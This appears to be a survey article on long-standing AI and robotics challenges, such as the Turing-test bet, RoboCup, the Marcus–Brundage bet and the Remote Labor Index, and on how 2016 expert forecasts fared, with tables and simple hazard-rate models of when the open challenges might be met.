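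| Challenge | Declared | Bar | Closest result | Open for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup | 1997 | Beat the World Cup holders by 2050 | First 11-a-side humanoid match, July 2026 | 29 years |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | April 2002 | Pass two-hour Turing test interviews by the end of 2029 | Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time after 15 minutes | 24 years 8 months |
| Coffee test | By 2010 | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | No public trial across many homes | At least 16 years |
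| Driving anywhere | January 2014 | Drive wherever a person could | Driverless taxis within set areas | Almost 13 years |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | December 2024 | Do 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | No ruling yet | 23 months |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | No pass mark | 41.3% of projects | 13 months |

### The Turing test with two-hour interviews

In April 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Turing had left many details of the test open, so Kurzweil set out rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.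 The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The closest result comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% when they didn't. Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) describes the character as an introverted young person who knew internet slang. In a second experiment, with 15-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA 17%.

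These results meet Turing's 1950 forecast that by 2000 judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. Judges facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time when it played the character and 64% when it did not. The forecast came true about 75 years after Turing made it, about 25 years late.

The bet is harder to win than Jones and Bergen's tests. Its interviews last eight times as long as their longer chats, and its committee can choose expert judges, whom Jones and Bergen have not yet tested. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that the short version is too easy because people do badly at it. It adds that a perfect imitation would score 50%, so 73% partly reflects judges' mistaken ideas of how people chat. Kurzweil has also been strict about what counts as a pass, and in 2014 he rejected a much-publicised one by the chatbot Eugene Goostman.

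The main obstacle now may be that nobody has arranged the test. No session seems to have taken place, and anyone who calls for one before 2029 has to pay for it. The rules also require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A model with a 50% chance in each trial would pass at least one of three 88% of the time, but all three only 13% of the time.

### Football, coffee and driving

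RoboCup's goal is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the latest World Cup winners, under FIFA's official rules, by the middle of the century. The first match between two full teams of humanoids took place only on 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea. B-Human, a team from Bremen, won 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

Robots still play football under conditions far from FIFA's. At a tournament in Beijing in August 2026, teams played two ten-minute halves on a 22-by-14-metre pitch, according to *Double victory in Beijing* (2026), from the German AI research centre DFKI. The pitch was larger than those at earlier RoboCup tournaments, but a World Cup pitch is about 23 times its size, and a World Cup match lasts four and a half times as long.

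The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026) argues that the robots' bodies are no longer the hard part. Of the 59 humanoid teams in Incheon, 38 used ready-made robots from one company, Booster Robotics, and could concentrate on software. That conclusion seems premature, because none of those robots has had to keep up with a professional footballer or tackle one safely, and robots that kick hard have already hurt bystanders at other events. The organisers will also have to agree on limits to a robot's size and shape, because FIFA sets none for players and a robot goalkeeper could be built as wide as the goal.

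Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The robot must find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug. Wozniak set no time limit, number of homes or success rate, so it is unclear whether one lucky demonstration would count. No robot seems to have passed a public trial across many unfamiliar kitchens.

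The standard for driving dates from January 2014, when the engineering body SAE International defined full automation as the ability to drive on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. No vehicle seems to have met the definition. Part of the reason may be commercial, since a taxi company can do good business without serving remote roads in bad weather.

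### The Marcus–Brundage bet, task by task

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

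Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges don't seem to have ruled on any task yet, so the evidence is indirect.

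| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | No direct trial | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Perhaps feasible by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No direct trial | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, weaker play in some commercial games | Close |
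| Write legal briefs without invented cases | No direct trial | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Frequent success on large programs, but not reliable | Close |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None | Far off |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | Far off |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Famous conjectures settled, with the human share in dispute | Arguable |
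| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Long proofs in Lean, but no trial on the required papers | Probably met |

AI was well short of the target a year ago. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that no system could do four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and that reading comprehension was the most likely success. AI has since improved quickly at games. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, probably close to the time a ten-year-old needs. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, however, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 runs played two levels higher.

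The difficulty in the code challenge is succeeding "reliably", as its terms require. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, solved 14 of them at least once but only four consistently. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that at the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check, models would succeed half the time at work that takes a person years, but 90% of the time only at work that takes hours or days.

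The bettors made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. They limited it to 20 papers from different fields whose proofs rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. AI still has to convert all 20 correctly.

Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, and those two could easily be the book and the screenplay, since Planned Obsolescence still called AI agents' writing poor in August. AI would then have to pass the other eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery, where the judges might decide that a proof is not a scientific discovery or that people guided it too much. Marcus therefore looks more likely to win, even if AI can do six or seven of the tasks by the deadline.

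### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as that of the professional who was paid to do the project. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

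The index has no pass mark, so there is no clear date on which machines will have met it. A score of 50% would be a sensible minimum for human level, because a professional would match or beat an equally good one at least half the time. The best agent is nine percentage points short of that. A client who needs every job done well would require a much higher score.

Work that involves other people may take longer. In August, Planned Obsolescence described it as unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, because nobody had publicly documented an agent doing so. It called a wedding for 100 guests clearly out of reach, since agents lacked the reliability and judgement to deal with all the suppliers and guests.

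### Thirty-two forecasts from 2016

All the open challenges above are on the list because somebody remembers them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers about 32 tasks, conducted in May and June 2016, before anyone knew the outcomes. The survey went to authors from two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Each task received 24 to 52 forecasts.

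The survey asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it wanted to. The median forecasts put 20 of the 32 within ten years. These are some of the tasks, with the forecasts turned into dates:

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new *Angry Birds* levels | 3 years, mid-2019 | No known success |
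| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years, early 2020 | Probably feasible by July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years, early 2022 | No known success |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from the screen image | 6 years, mid-2022 | No known success |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 9.6 years, early 2026 | Probably March 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 years, spring 2028 | In effect, April 2026 |
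| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 years, mid-2049 | No known success |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years, spring 2050 | November 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 43.4 years, late 2059 | Partly, in 2026 |

Among the tasks AI has clearly done, the forecast was furthest off for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best student scored 90. The result came about 24 years earlier than forecast.

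Machines have met the Putnam challenge but not *Angry Birds*, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave *Angry Birds* a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years and the Putnam a 5% chance. This is the most striking pair of forecasts on the list, and most of the others were much closer to the outcome.

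Beating the best players at *Angry Birds* may also be feasible by now. A laboratory whose model can master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 could probably train one to do it within a year, but has little reason to. The laundry forecast was more clearly wrong. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but almost five years after the forecast date, no published comparison seems to show one keeping up with a shop employee.

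The forecast for running was too cautious. In April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing without remote control in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record (The Next Web, *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*, 2026). At that pace, it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12:49. The Associated Press (2026) describes the event as a race for robots, so Lightning has not beaten the fastest runners head to head.

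### How many came early, late or not yet

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post from February 2023, judged that AI had met ten of the 32 tasks. Its author thought the true number was probably between seven and 15, and later said that GPT-4, released that March, could also write the essay. Adding the essay, the Putnam and the race to the original ten makes 13.

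| Median forecast date | Met | No known success |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2026 | 10 | 11 |
| Later | 3 | 8 |

At least 11 of the 13 successes came before the median forecast date. The blog post doesn't date the other two, sorting very long lists of numbers and grouping unfamiliar pictures, so they may have been slightly early or up to about two years late.

The count of 11 overdue tasks is an upper limit, because nobody seems to have rescored the whole list since 2023. The 11 include translating as well as an untrained bilingual person and reading aloud like a voice actor. Current models can very probably do both, though they may have met either challenge late.

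As a group, the experts forecast fairly well. The blog post measured their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Stretching all their waiting times by half would have raised the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29. By early 2023 they had therefore judged the overall pace about right. They had underestimated progress in writing and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

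### What holds the open cases back

| Main obstacle | Open cases |
|---|---|
| Physical action | RoboCup, the coffee test, driving anywhere, laundry |
| Long or open-ended work | Remote Labor Index, bug-free programs, prize-winning books and screenplays |
| Unclear rules | Humanity's Last Exam, which has no human score to match |
| Few people trying | Kapor–Kurzweil bet, *Angry Birds*, StarCraft II from the screen image, the full game of Dota 2, Olympiad gold with Lean and open-source software |

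Some cases belong in more than one row. The coffee test, for example, requires both a capable robot and a decision about how many kitchens it must succeed in to pass. P versus NP fits none of the rows, since it is precisely stated and heavily studied, and remains unsolved only because it is hard.

The challenges in the last row may be met within months of somebody taking an interest, because a company that already has a strong enough model needs only a reason to enter. Physical tasks have usually needed better machines as well as better software, although robots' benchmark scores have risen much faster since June 2026.

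### Two forecasts for two old challenges

The Lindy rule and a rising hazard rate give very different forecasts for the Kapor–Kurzweil bet and RoboCup. Suppose that the hazard rate is now r per year and doubles every two years. The chance of success within s years is then

1 − exp(−(2r / ln 2) × (2^(s/2) − 1)).

The table uses the 5% starting rate from the earlier comparison of models, and a second, much lower rate for RoboCup. For the bet, it shows when a computer would pass under the same rules, even after the deadline.

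| Challenge and model | By end of 2029 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, Lindy rule | 11% | 29% | 49% | 2051 |
| Bet, rate rising from 5% | 23% | 99% | Over 99% | End of 2031 |
| RoboCup, Lindy rule | 9% | 26% | 45% | 2055 |
| RoboCup, rate rising from 5% | 23% | 99% | Over 99% | End of 2031 |
| RoboCup, rate rising from 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% | Over 99% | 2042 |

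The two formulas' median dates for the bet are about 20 years apart, and both formulas look too pessimistic about the 2029 deadline. Users forecasting on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put the chance at 85%. They could consider how well AI models already do in short tests, which neither formula takes into account.

For RoboCup, a starting rate of 5% is far too high, because humanoids have only just played their first full match against each other. A rate of 0.1% is more believable, but nothing in the record supports it over 0.01%. Using the lower rate moves the median date only from 2042 to 2049. The doubling time matters much more. If the rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years instead of every two, the chance that robots will beat the World Cup holders by the end of 2050 falls from over 99% to 18%.
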